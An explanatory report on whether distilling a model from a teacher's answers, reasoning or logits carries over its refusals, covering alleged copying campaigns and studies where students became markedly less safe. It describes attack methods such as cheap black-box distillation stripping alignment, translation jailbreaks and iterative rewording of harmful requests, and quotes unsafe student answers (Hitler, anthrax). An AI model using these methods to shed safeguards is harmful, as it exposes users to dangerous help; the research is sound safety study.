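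The companies have not supported these predictions with measurements. Neither Anthropic's post nor the Forum's brief contains a safety test of a copied model, and the internal study OpenAI describes is about the transfer of cyber capability. Outsiders can't compare a rival's model just before and just after it trained on Claude's text, and the rival may add more safety training before releasing it.

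Outsiders often can't be sure that distillation took place. Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model through distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* describes research in which K3's output closely resembled the hidden reasoning of Claude and GPT models on certain prompts. The researchers cautioned that this resemblance "cannot causally establish distillation".

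### What the campaigns asked for

Anthropic attributes more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges it reported in February to MiniMax, which it says wanted Claude's skill at coding and at using and coordinating software tools. It says Moonshot was responsible for another 3.4 million, aimed at coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. It attributes just over 150,000 to DeepSeek, which it says asked Claude to solve reasoning problems and to grade answers against a written rubric, so that DeepSeek could use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

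Anthropic also says DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train its models to steer conversations away from those subjects. If so, DeepSeek was using sampled text to teach a disposition, though not one Anthropic would call a safeguard. A developer who wants a student to decline or deflect certain questions can ask the teacher for examples. Whether the companies' prediction holds therefore depends on what the copying developer wants as well as on what text can transmit.

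### Why safety might be left behind

Prompts about programming rarely give the teacher a reason to refuse. In one prompt that Anthropic reports seeing many times with slight variations, the user tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and asks for insights supported by "complete and transparent reasoning". Claude would answer this, and a student trained on the answer would learn something about data analysis but nothing directly about how to handle requests for malware.

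Volume could make up for some of this. If one exchange in a thousand ended in a refusal, 16 million exchanges would include 16,000 refusals, about as many as the largest set of plain refusals in the experiments below. But they would be only 0.1% of the text, and a developer building a coding assistant would probably delete them. Even without refusals in the text, a student may still learn caution. Tang and Yen's students became either more or less inclined to avoid harm after training on science and mathematics answers that contained no refusals.

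The mix of prompts may also have changed since February. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published in September, discussed distillation again. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, Anthropic now accuses Moonshot of forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude, nearly 300,000 of them in one ten-day stretch, and of training on the exchanges. Ordinary customers ask about many subjects. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked whether a person tracked across hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. Text collected this way should contain more refusals and more careful partial answers than text collected with coding prompts. If the allegation is true and Moonshot didn't filter out the refusals, the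 argument that copiers see few refusals is weaker for Moonshot than it was in February.

Training can also erode the student's existing caution. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that chat models can lose some of their refusals after training on entirely harmless examples. In *What Is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), He, Xia and Henderson looked for the harmless examples that do the most damage. Lists, bullet points and mathematics questions were common among them, all of which developers collect in large numbers when they copy a model's reasoning.

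Fine-tuning can erode a model's safety behavior even without a teacher. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* reports a comparison in which the small chat models it used as students were instead trained on a standard set of about 15,000 harmless instructions and reference answers. When this text was formatted with the usual chat template, the harmful-compliance rate on HarmBench rose from 12.2% to 22.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 17.7% to 31.9% for Qwen2.5-3B. Without the template, both rates barely changed. For Gemma 2 2B, training with the template raised the rate by less than two points on HarmBench, but from 16.0% to 53.2% on another test, SORRY-Bench.

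A rival that trained a chat model on millions of Claude's coding answers might therefore weaken that model's refusals, even if all the answers were harmless. The rival's choice of formatting could matter as much as what Claude wrote.

External safeguards leave little trace in the collected text. When a classifier blocks a prompt, the customer gets an error or a stock message, which is useless for training, so the student has no example for that prompt. An output filter may even improve the text. Suppose a teacher complies with 1% of a set of harmful requests and the filter catches nine out of ten of those answers. The copying developer then sees compliance in only about 0.1% of cases, so the student learns from behaviour that is safer than the teacher's own. But the student does not inherit the filter itself. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model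 capabilities* reports a related concern from OpenAI that someone could train on extracted reasoning without preserving the safeguards OpenAI applies to the answers users see.

### Copying a medical model from harmless answers

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, simulated the kind of copying that worries AI companies. They used Meditron-7B, an open medical model, as the teacher and treated it as a commercial service that returned only text. They sent it 48,000 questions from public medical datasets and recorded one deterministic answer to each. They then trained Llama 3 8B on 25,000 of these question-and-answer pairs, which included no harmful requests or refusals. They kept the cost of the whole attack to about $12 by using LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

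The safety test used 50 harmful medical prompts on subjects such as self-harm, bioterrorism and drug misuse, all written for the study. The student gave unsafe answers to 86% of them, compared with 66% for Meditron and 46% for the Llama model before distillation.

Jahan and Sun conclude that medical skill transferred while alignment collapsed, but imitation could explain half of the loss in safety. The original Llama model was safer than its teacher, Meditron, so copying Meditron perfectly would have raised the student's rate of unsafe answers from 46% to 66%. The other 20 points, or ten answers on this test, need another explanation. Erosion is the obvious candidate, since harmless training text can cause it without a teacher. To distinguish erosion from imitation, Jahan and Sun would have needed to train another copy of Llama on human-written answers to the same questions.

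The experiment shows that someone can cheaply produce a medical chatbot that is much less safe than the model they started with. It is weaker evidence about what would happen with a more cautious teacher, because the teacher used here, Meditron, itself failed on two out of three prompts.

### What early imitation passed on

Imitation can make a student safer if the student has had no safety training, because it has no refusals to lose. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues studied such students in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained open models, mostly LLaMA models that had learned only to predict text, on ChatGPT's answers, which many developers then hoped would be a cheap way to match ChatGPT. The students picked up its confident, well-organised style, which often impressed human raters. But on tests of knowledge and problem-solving, they improved little except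 on the kinds of task that the training text covered well. They also picked up some of ChatGPT's restraint and wrote less toxic text than before.

Manners and mildness transferred better than ability, which is almost the reverse of what the companies now predict. The finding about ability is dated, because developers now get far better results by training small models on long worked reasoning. The finding about toxicity is also narrow, since a model can avoid offensive language and still politely explain how to do something dangerous.

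The study helps explain why later experiments look so much worse for safety. Most of them start from chat models that already refuse most harmful requests, so imitation has to preserve or improve on that training. An average answer from even a good teacher may not be enough to do this.

### An attempt to teach refusals

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tested imitation in a setting where it should have had a better chance of passing on safety. They trained students on a cautious teacher's responses to harmful requests, rather than on harmless answers. Users can sometimes get past a chat model's refusals by translating a request into a language such as Swahili or Bengali, and the researchers wanted to fix this known weakness.

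Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher and sent it 28,190 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages from the XSafety collection. Because OpenAI did not expose the model's logits, they used LoRA to train three chat models on its text answers. They then tested the three models on 3,150 prompts from another collection, MultiJail. Six of the test's ten languages were absent from the training text. GPT-4o graded each answer as safe, unsafe or invalid (incoherent or irrelevant).

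The teacher's harmful-compliance rate on the test was 3.1%. All three students started with higher rates, and all three rates rose further in the main runs.

| Student | Before distillation | After all of o1-mini's answers | After its simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 11.96% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.03% |

Zhang and colleagues repeated the training on the full set of answers to see how much the rates varied. Gemma's rate ranged from 18.8% to 21.6% in five runs, and Qwen's from 8.2% to 8.9%, so chance variation between runs does not explain their increases. Llama's four runs ranged from 11.7% to 13.9%, on either side of its original rate, and the change was not statistically significant. But in three of those runs the share of safe answers fell from 77% to about 71%, because the student gave more invalid ones.

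LoRA doesn't explain the result, since training all of Gemma's weights produced a rate of 19.8%. The rate also rose in larger students, though the size of the increase varied a lot. Llama 2 13B went from 3.2% to 11.6%, Gemma 3 12B from 4.8% to 11.6%, and Qwen3 14B only from 6.9% to 7.7%.

For Qwen3 8B, some of the increase may reflect better language skills. Before distillation, 87% of its answers in Swahili were invalid, and an incoherent answer can't do much harm. After distillation, it wrote fewer invalid answers in Swahili and more unsafe ones. The student became more dangerous, but it may not have had a disposition to refuse in Swahili before distillation.

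### Why simple refusals seem to copy better

Zhang and colleagues suspected that o1-mini's more sophisticated answers were making the students less safe. They used Gemma 3 12B to sort all 28,190 answers. It classified 57.2% as simple refusals, which decline directly or avoid engaging with the subject, and 33.1% as boundary refusals, which are technically safe but discuss the sensitive subject in some depth. The remaining 9.7% fitted neither description. When they retrained the students on the simple refusals alone, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been before distillation. Gemma still became less safe, but the decline was much smaller than with the full set of answers.

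A likely explanation is that simple refusals resemble one another. Thousands of them begin with some version of "I can't help with that", so the examples all train the student to produce a similar opening, and it only has to learn which prompts call for it. The teacher is also nearly certain to refuse the worst requests, so for those requests the student should learn almost as much from sampled text as from the full probabilities.

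A boundary refusal begins much like a helpful answer and is safe mostly because of what the teacher left out. The loss rewards the student for predicting each token the teacher wrote, but it has no term for the omitted content. Most of the written tokens are ordinary prose about the sensitive subject, so a weak student could easily learn to give such prompts long, informative answers without learning where the teacher would have stopped.

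Zhang and colleagues give examples that fit this explanation. Asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini mentioned motorways and employment but said they were inseparable from the regime's crimes. The Gemma student began in the same measured tone, then listed anti-Semitism among the ideas that had resonated with Germans. Asked in Korean whether someone posting anthrax in a letter needed to wear gloves, the teacher refused outright. The distilled Llama student recommended gloves, suggested telling medical staff about any exposure, and added that handling anthrax requires professional training. Its response had the disclaimers and concern for safety of a careful answer, but it should have refused the request.

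These two examples were picked from thousands, and nobody has traced either to particular training answers. But they show how a student could copy the manner of a boundary refusal and miss its purpose. In principle, logits might help because they show how close the teacher came to refusing. Zhang and colleagues had expected this, but they cite an anonymous comparison that found even larger losses with logits.

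### What the design leaves open

The improvement from simple refusals is promising, but Zhang and colleagues trained on those alone, so they removed the 2,734 answers that fitted neither category along with the boundary refusals. By their definition, this leftover group includes answers that complied with a harmful request. If o1-mini complied as often on the training prompts as it did on the test, about 870 of its 28,190 answers were harmful. Qi and colleagues had undone the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo with only ten openly harmful examples, so several hundred could do serious damage. Part of the benefit that Zhang and colleagues attribute to removing nuance may therefore have come from removing harmful answers.

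The category of boundary refusals is also broad. Zhang and colleagues told the sorting model to include lists, bullet points and mathematics questions, because earlier research had linked these formats with a loss of safety. A student might therefore have improved because it saw fewer lists, whatever the lists were about. The improvement could also come from the smaller dataset, which contained 43% fewer answers. Zhang and colleagues report no run on a random sample of the same size, and no repeated runs for this version. Llama's drop to 5.9% is far larger than the variation between its earlier runs, but Qwen's improvement over its original rate is only 1.7 percentage points.

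It would be fairly easy to run one comparison that removes only the harmful answers and another that keeps the boundary refusals but rewrites their lists as paragraphs. Until someone runs these comparisons, the evidence that training on simple refusals works is stronger than the evidence for any particular explanation of why.

It is also unclear what the safer students learned, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test them for over-refusal. The students still solved school mathematics problems, so they hadn't learned to refuse everything, but those problems don't sound dangerous. A test for over-refusal would need prompts that do, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose, which o1-mini might answer carefully and a student trained only on simple refusals might refuse. A developer who deletes every boundary refusal also deletes the teacher's examples of how to handle such questions.

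It is also unclear whether the students inherited anything from o1-mini in particular, because a short refusal looks much the same whichever model wrote it. Zhang and colleagues did not train a copy of each student on another teacher's refusals or on a fixed sentence. Sumit and colleagues found that training on a fixed sentence could produce most of the apparent inheritance in two of their three model families. Whether the effect depends on the teacher may not matter to a developer who only wants fewer harmful answers, but it matters for the claim that a teacher's caution can pass through text.

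Zhang and colleagues suggest two further causes for the original decline. One is that distillation amplifies the teacher's own weaknesses. They base this on studies of other traits, such as gender bias, in which students became more biased than their teachers. Amplification is possible here, but a student that only copied a teacher with a 3.1% failure rate would not end up at 21.6%. They don't report whether the students fail on the same prompts as o1-mini, which would be one way to check.

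The other is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while it learns a new task. The students' scores in school mathematics did fall, from 70.4% to 62.6% for Llama, from 60.6% to 53.0% for Gemma and from 92.1% to 87.5% for Qwen. But when Zhang and colleagues trained on simple refusals alone, the mathematics scores were about as low, while safety improved in two of the three students. So forgetting may have contributed to the loss of safety, but a general loss of old skills can't fully explain it.

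### Different traits change in different directions

Distillation can change more than harmful compliance. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares ordinary instruction-tuned models with models distilled from a reasoning teacher, usually by training on its written reasoning. The distilled models gave stereotyped answers to benign prompts more often (10.5% compared with 4.9%) and toxic answers slightly more often (20.3% compared with 17.7%). They declined only about 8% of questions about events after their training data ended, even though they couldn't know the answers. Yet they refused far too many harmless prompts about ethics.

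The distilled models did much better on privacy than the instruction-tuned ones. In the hardest test, the prompt included three examples that encouraged the model to reveal private information. The instruction-tuned models leaked it 96.5% of the time and the distilled models 49.7%. With three examples that encouraged discretion, the rates were 22.4% and 5.1%. These are averages over groups of models that also differ in other ways, so they can't show which changes came from the teacher. But a developer who tested only for privacy would have reached the opposite conclusion about whether distillation made the models safer from one who tested only for stereotypes.

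## Reasoning traces and other partial access

Many developers can see more than a teacher's final answers but not its full logits. They may get a summary of its reasoning, the full reasoning, or the probabilities of a few tokens at each position. Full reasoning matters most for safety, because it can include the rule that led to a refusal. The leading American companies hide it, partly to stop others from copying their models' abilities.

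### Degrees of access

| What the developer sees | What it contains | What it can show about a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | The reply to the user | That the teacher refused this request once |
| Summaries of reasoning | A short paraphrase of the steps before the reply | Perhaps the general reason |
| Full reasoning | Every token the teacher wrote before the reply | The reason as the teacher wrote it, with any rule it cited |
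| Top token probabilities | The few likeliest tokens at each position | Whether the teacher might have begun differently |
| Full logits | A score for every token in the vocabulary | How likely every possible next token was |

These kinds of access can't be strictly ranked. Someone with the teacher's full reasoning but no probabilities may know why it refused but not how often it does so, while someone with probabilities for only the reply may know how often it refuses but not why.

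OpenAI, Google and Anthropic typically give customers the final answer and a short summary of the reasoning. Some commercial services have also returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens for certain models, but OpenAI's description of what users normally see doesn't include these. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen models, can read its full reasoning and compute all its logits. Outsiders have sometimes obtained hidden reasoning from closed models, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*.

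A few probabilities per position can be nearly as informative as the full set. In the earlier example, the teacher refuses with probability 0.90, answers cautiously with 0.09 and complies with 0.01. A service that returned only the top two probabilities would show 0.90 and 0.09, and the customer could calculate that the rest add up to 0.01. The customer could then train the student to match those two values and the remainder.

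The customer would still see these probabilities only for each position in the answer the teacher wrote. If the teacher refused, the customer might see that "Sure" had a 1% chance of being the first token, but not what the teacher would have written after it. The teacher might have complied, or it might have refused in the next sentence. On-policy distillation depends on that information, and a developer can get it only by having the teacher score text other than its own answer.

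### Why reasoning can teach more than the answer

A reasoning trace is the text that a model writes before its reply. The model samples it one token at a time, so it is as noisy a training signal as any other sampled text, and it doesn't record the other tokens the model was likely to choose. Traces are valuable for their content, and the Frontier Model Forum calls them a prime target for copying because they reflect how a model reaches its answer.

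Suppose a teacher model replies "I can't help with that" to two users, one who asked how much of a sedative would go unnoticed in a drink and another who asked for a neighbour's medical records. A student trained only on the replies has to infer from many examples what such requests have in common. In its full reasoning, the teacher might have written that the first request involves drugging someone without consent and that the second would expose private information. A student that learns to write such reasons before it replies has a better chance of recognising the same problem in a differently worded request.

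The teacher's reasoning can also help with boundary refusals, which students seem to copy badly because the loss can't reward them for leaving out what the teacher left out. If the teacher writes "I can describe the symptoms of an overdose but shouldn't give the amount" before answering, the student can learn to predict a sentence that states what to omit.

For a reasoning model, the logits of the reply alone can be surprisingly uninformative. The chance of a given reply is a sum over everything the model might think first:

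p(reply | prompt) = Σᵣ p(r | prompt) × p(reply | prompt, r)

Suppose a teacher concludes in 70% of its reasoning traces that a question about doses probably comes from a nurse, and in the other 30% that the user may be at risk. It helps 99% of the time after the first kind of trace and 1% of the time after the second, so it helps in about 70% of cases overall. A developer who looked at the probabilities after a single trace would see either 99% or 1%, because the trace has already largely determined whether the teacher helps. To find out how likely each kind of trace was, the developer needs many traces or the logits for the reasoning itself.

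A model's written reasoning isn't always an accurate account of what produced its answer. A student can still learn to write a sensible reason and act on it, but it may equally learn to write the reason without acting on it.

### What OpenAI's comparison measured

On 20 November 2026, OpenAI published a comparison of students trained on reasoning summaries with students trained on full reasoning. The teacher, a model of the same class as OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra, worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. All the students started from the same pretrained model. Some were fine-tuned on what users normally see, which includes summaries instead of the full reasoning, and others on the teacher's exact reasoning. After this supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI gave the students a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions.

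The students then took two tests of cyber capability. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers. The scores below are for the largest amount of computation allowed per answer, about 520,000 weighted output tokens. They come from OpenAI's charts, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report.

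| Test and stage of training | With summaries | With exact reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, after fine-tuning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after fine-tuning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Exact reasoning helped in all four comparisons, but results differed at smaller token budgets. After reinforcement learning, with about 16,000 tokens per answer, the student taught with summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, while the student taught with exact reasoning scored 13.6%. Okdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* says that at this stage exact reasoning gave an advantage only at the largest budget tested. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* says more loosely that the advantage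 persisted at "higher inference budgets".

The reversal may occur because students trained on long reasoning learn to reason at length and run out of tokens. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) found a similar trade-off when they shortened about 283,000 correct traces from each of two teachers to between 8.6% and 21% of their original length. Students trained on the shortened traces wrote much shorter answers but were less accurate at every model size than students trained on the full traces.

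OpenAI concluded that protecting its reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber skills, and it plans to test other students and training methods. Its figures also show that a developer copying the model can make large gains without the hidden reasoning. On SEC-bench Pro, reinforcement learning raised the score of the student taught with summaries by 29 points, far more than exact reasoning added at either stage.

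Other researchers are more sceptical about the protection. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that once students had further reinforcement learning, data that customers can easily get from current services improved reasoning as much as full hidden traces did. For *CoT-Proxy* (2026), Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano trained a small Qwen model on the visible outputs and reasoning summaries of GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model. The Qwen model's success rate rose from 7% to 48% on AppWorld, a test of multi-step tasks in simulated apps, and from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs.

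Kopiczko and colleagues also used a KL loss, but only to keep the student close to its earlier version. They computed it on text the student had generated before training, so they didn't need the teacher's logits. The loss might also protect refusals the student already had, but their results are for task success, so this is a guess.

OpenAI's study measured cyber capability, not safety dispositions. A student that scores 36% on ExploitBench might help criminals or refuse them all, since the score doesn't count refusals. The study therefore doesn't show whether exact reasoning would make a copy more or less cautious, and it could plausibly do either, depending on the prompts. Reasoning about programming tasks mostly teaches programming, while reasoning about dangerous requests may contain the rules a rival's student would need to refuse such requests. A company that hides all of its model's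 reasoning may make unauthorised copies both less capable and less safe.

### DeepSeek's distilled models

DeepSeek trained its six small R1 models on full reasoning traces without using logits. It fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked reasoning, and left out the reinforcement learning that R1 had gone through. Its goal was to teach the students to solve problems, and safety was at most secondary.

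The NSA, CISA and FBI allege in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that DeepSeek ran distillation campaigns against American models to train R1. If this is true, some of what the small models learned from R1 may have come originally from those models.

Arrieta and Ugarte (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, tested the "70b version" of R1, which by its size must be the distilled Llama model. They gave this model and a test version of OpenAI's o3-mini 1,260 unsafe requests generated by an automated tool. The DeepSeek model gave unsafe responses to 12% and o3-mini to 1.2%. This difference provides little evidence about distillation because the two models have different developers and training, and o3-mini ran on OpenAI's servers, where external safeguards may have blocked some requests.

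Measuring the effect of distillation would require comparing each student with the model DeepSeek started from, and sources disagree about which models those were. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), which evaluates all six students, lists an instruction-tuned starting model for each. DeepSeek's own release lists an instruction-tuned model only for the 70-billion-parameter student, and versions that hadn't been through the usual chat training for the other five.

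If DeepSeek's list is correct, five of the six students had little refusal behavior for distillation to remove. Finding that one of them is less safe than the instruction-tuned Qwen or Llama model of the same size would show that R1's text taught safety less well than Alibaba's or Meta's own training, but not that distillation had eroded the student's safety. Only the largest student can be compared directly before and after distillation, because it started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

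These models also can't show whether logits would have helped, because DeepSeek didn't release a second set of students trained on R1's probabilities. Someone with enough hardware could run that experiment, because R1's weights are public.

### Training on reasoning about a policy

Deliberative alignment uses reasoning traces to teach safety directly. A team at OpenAI developed it because a model can reason well about a safety policy that it has in front of it, but including the whole policy in every prompt is slow and expensive, and the model may overlook the relevant part. The training is meant to make that unnecessary, and usually works as follows:

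1. The developer collects harmful and harmless prompts and labels each with a category, such as self-harm or privacy.
2. A reasoning model receives each prompt together with the written policy for its category. It writes out its reasoning and then a reply.
3. A second model grades the results, and the developer discards the bad ones.
4. The developer removes the policy from the prompts and trains the student on what remains, so the student has to produce the reasoning from the prompt alone.
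5. The developer often adds reinforcement learning that rewards safe replies.

In OpenAI's version, the teacher and the student can be the same model. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang of the University of Maryland studied the harder case, in which one model teaches another. Their seven teachers were the six distilled R1 models and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The six students were instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They learned from text sampled from the teachers, not from the teachers' logits.

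Deliberative alignment made students harder to trick. Pathmanathan and Huang had another language model reword harmful requests for up to eight rounds, stopping if the student complied. Llama 3.2 1B complied with 88% of requests before deliberative alignment and 68% after. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate fell from 68% to 18%. Unlike the evaluations of the R1 models, this test compares each student with itself before training. It also measures resistance to rewording, which a student that had only memorised a refusal sentence would probably lack.

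Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but their students weren't consistently safer. Sharing a starting model with the student didn't guarantee that a teacher would do well either. Earlier work had linked the gap between teacher and student to the difference in their sizes, but that pattern disappeared with more models and more training data. Reinforcement learning didn't close the gap.

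Small teachers also damaged the students' other abilities. When the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from the reasoning of the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, its scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by 48% to 57%. A developer who chose this teacher because it happened to produce a safe student would end up with a much less capable model.

The students may have learned the policy, as the teachers applied it, and the filter's standard of safety, rather than the teachers' own dispositions. Each teacher had the policy in its context while it wrote, and the filter removed answers that broke the policy. The filter, Llama Guard 3, was also the grader, so some of the measured safety may reflect its particular criteria. The result is good news for developers because it suggests that they can teach caution with an ordinary open reasoning model and a written policy, without access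 to Claude's or GPT's hidden reasoning.

### Why students still give unsafe answers

Pathmanathan and Huang asked the trained students to answer each harmful prompt eight times. For many prompts that a student had failed when it answered only once, more than half of the eight answers were safe. The students had learned to reason about safety but applied that reasoning unreliably. Even the unsafe answers tended to include some reasoning.

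They suspected that the unsafe answers came from habits the student had before training. To check, they took the KL divergence between the trained student and its original version at every position in a prompt and the answer to it, and averaged it over all L tokens of the two together:

average KL = (1/L) Σₜ KL(trained student ‖ original student, at position t)

Unsafe answers had a lower average, meaning that the trained and original students agreed more about them. The difference was clearer in the models' internal activations, which were more alike at the last token of an unsafe answer than at the last token of a safe one. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore attribute the unsafe behaviour to the original student, which they call the base model.

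This fits the results, but another explanation is possible. Deliberative alignment teaches a distinctive way of refusing, in which the model discusses the policy and then refuses. The original student wouldn't have written this, so the two versions of the student should disagree about such answers. A helpful answer to a harmful request is more like ordinary prose, so they would agree on it whatever had caused the answer. A stronger test would check whether the original student tended to give the same unsafe answers to the same prompts.

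Either way, the finding offers a way to choose a safer answer. The student writes eight answers, and the software compares the student's activations on each with the original student's and returns the answer where they differ most. The table gives the average relative change from the single-answer result, over 42 combinations of teacher and student before reinforcement learning. DAN, WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT are collections of harmful requests, many of them disguised, so a negative number in those columns is an improvement, while in the last two columns it is a loss of ability.

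| How the software picks from eight answers | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | +1.5% | −0.3% | +2.6% | −1.6% | −1.0% |
| Highest self-certainty | +46.2% | +75.5% | +87.2% | +6.0% | −5.8% |
| Largest average KL from the original | −19.1% | −17.0% | −31.9% | −29.8% | −36.4% |
| Least similar activations | −28.2% | −31.3% | −35.4% | −7.6% | −11.4% |

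A student that complied with 40% of the DAN prompts would thus comply with about 29% when the software compared activations. After reinforcement learning, the reductions were 21.9%, 35.3% and 48.0%. The paper calls the loss of ability minimal, but an 11% fall in general knowledge seems more than minimal.

Self-certainty measures how confident a model is in the tokens it writes. Choosing the answer with the highest self-certainty greatly increased harmful compliance. These students were often most confident when their answers were unsafe, so a developer can't use their confidence as a sign that they have applied the policy correctly.

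The remedy also takes more compute to run, because the software needs eight answers and both versions of the student for every prompt. It is an external safeguard that leaves the student's weights unchanged, so anyone who downloads the student and runs it without the software gets the unreliable version. A developer could try training the student further on the answers the software selects, which might turn some of the improvement into a disposition.

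## Distillation by developers who hold the teacher's weights

A developer who holds a teacher's weights can compute the teacher's probabilities for any text, at any stage of the student's training. The stage largely determines whether the student can copy refusals. A student that matches its teacher on web pages learns how the teacher predicts web pages. If it matches the teacher on conversations, it can also learn how the teacher responds to harmful requests. Google has done both with its Gemma models, and Alibaba used conversations to distil its small Qwen3 models.

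### What each stage can copy

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of documents and code. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, first by training it on example conversations and then usually with reinforcement learning. Most refusal behaviour comes from post-training.

Suppose a pretraining document is a forum thread in which someone asks how to start a car without its key. The teacher assigns probabilities to possible replies, such as a joke, a warning or a technical answer. It can give the technical answer a high probability even if it would refuse the same request from a user, because it is predicting what a forum member would write. Ordinary documents also lack the template marker that opens a chat model's turn, which is where a refusal would start.

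Post-training text does contain that marker. If the teacher would refuse a user's harmful request 90% of the time, the student's targets for the next few tokens directly reflect that probability. This happens only if the developer includes harmful requests in the training data.

### Gemma 2

Google released Gemma 2 in 2024 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), the Gemma team at Google DeepMind pretrained the largest model in the ordinary way and the two smaller ones on the probabilities of a larger model. At each position, with p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, the loss was:

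pretraining loss = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

This differs from the KL loss only by a term that depends on the teacher alone, so the student's gradients are the same.

The team wanted to improve small models by means other than training them on more text. In a trial with 500 billion tokens, a 2-billion-parameter model averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks after ordinary training and 67.7 after distillation from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The team doesn't name the teacher for the released models, but it mentions a "target distillation from 27B to 9B", so the 9-billion-parameter model probably learned from the 27-billion-parameter one.

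In post-training, the team fine-tuned the models on conversations in which a larger teacher had written most of the answers, and also ran on-policy distillation, which used the teacher's probabilities. Some prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots that probably includes requests a model should refuse. The team removed unsafe answers from the training data. It also included examples of hedging and refusal, as Google later did for Gemma 4.

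The models then went through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate reward model learns from human preferences to score answers and the chat model is trained to get higher scores. Gemma 2's reward model was about ten times as large as the chat model. A small Gemma 2 model could therefore have learned to refuse from its teacher's written answers, the teacher's probabilities, or the reward model, and the published account provides no way to separate their effects.

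The largest Gemma 2 model, with 27 billion parameters, is also an imperfect comparison. It had no teacher in pretraining, but the team describes one post-training recipe for all three sizes, so it may still have learned from a larger model's answers.

### Gemma 3 and its 256 logits

With Gemma 3, Google extended distillation in pretraining to every model size, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) doesn't identify the teacher for this stage. Earlier studies had often found that a small student learns better from a smaller teacher. In the report's experiment, this held for short training runs, but the larger teacher was better in longer ones.

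At two bytes per logit, a teacher's full distribution over a vocabulary of 262,000 entries takes up 524 kilobytes per token. The largest Gemma 3 model was trained on 14 trillion tokens, so storing all its teacher's logits would take more than 7 million terabytes.

The team therefore used only 256 logits per token. It drew them at random, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, then set the probability of every other token to zero and rescaled the probabilities of the sampled tokens to add up to 1. Storing these logits for the same 14 trillion tokens would take about 18,000 terabytes, at five bytes for each logit and its token ID together. The team doesn't say whether it saved the logits in advance or computed them during training.

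A more common shortcut is top-k storage, which keeps only the k most likely tokens at each position. With k = 256, the 257th most likely token never appears in the student's target, no matter how often the student trains on that position. Random sampling, by contrast, gives every token some chance of appearing.

How well sampling preserves rare behaviour depends on whether the same token can be drawn twice, which the Gemma team doesn't specify. If it can, a token with a probability of 1% has a 92% chance of being among the 256 draws, but one with a probability of 0.1% has only a 23% chance. The rarer token gets roughly its true probability when it is drawn and zero otherwise, so its average target is only about a quarter of what it should be. If all 256 tokens have to be different, both would almost always be included. Either way, a teacher's 1% chance of starting to comply with a harmful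 request would mostly survive, but a 0.1% chance might not.

DeepSeek seems to have solved the storage problem differently. According to a comparison of training reports by VESSL AI, a technology vendor, DeepSeek trained its V4 model with reverse KL over the full vocabulary and cached the teacher's hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers, typically a few thousand, from which the model's last layer computes the logits. It is much shorter than the full list of logits, and a developer can recompute every logit from it, but only with access to the teacher's last layer.

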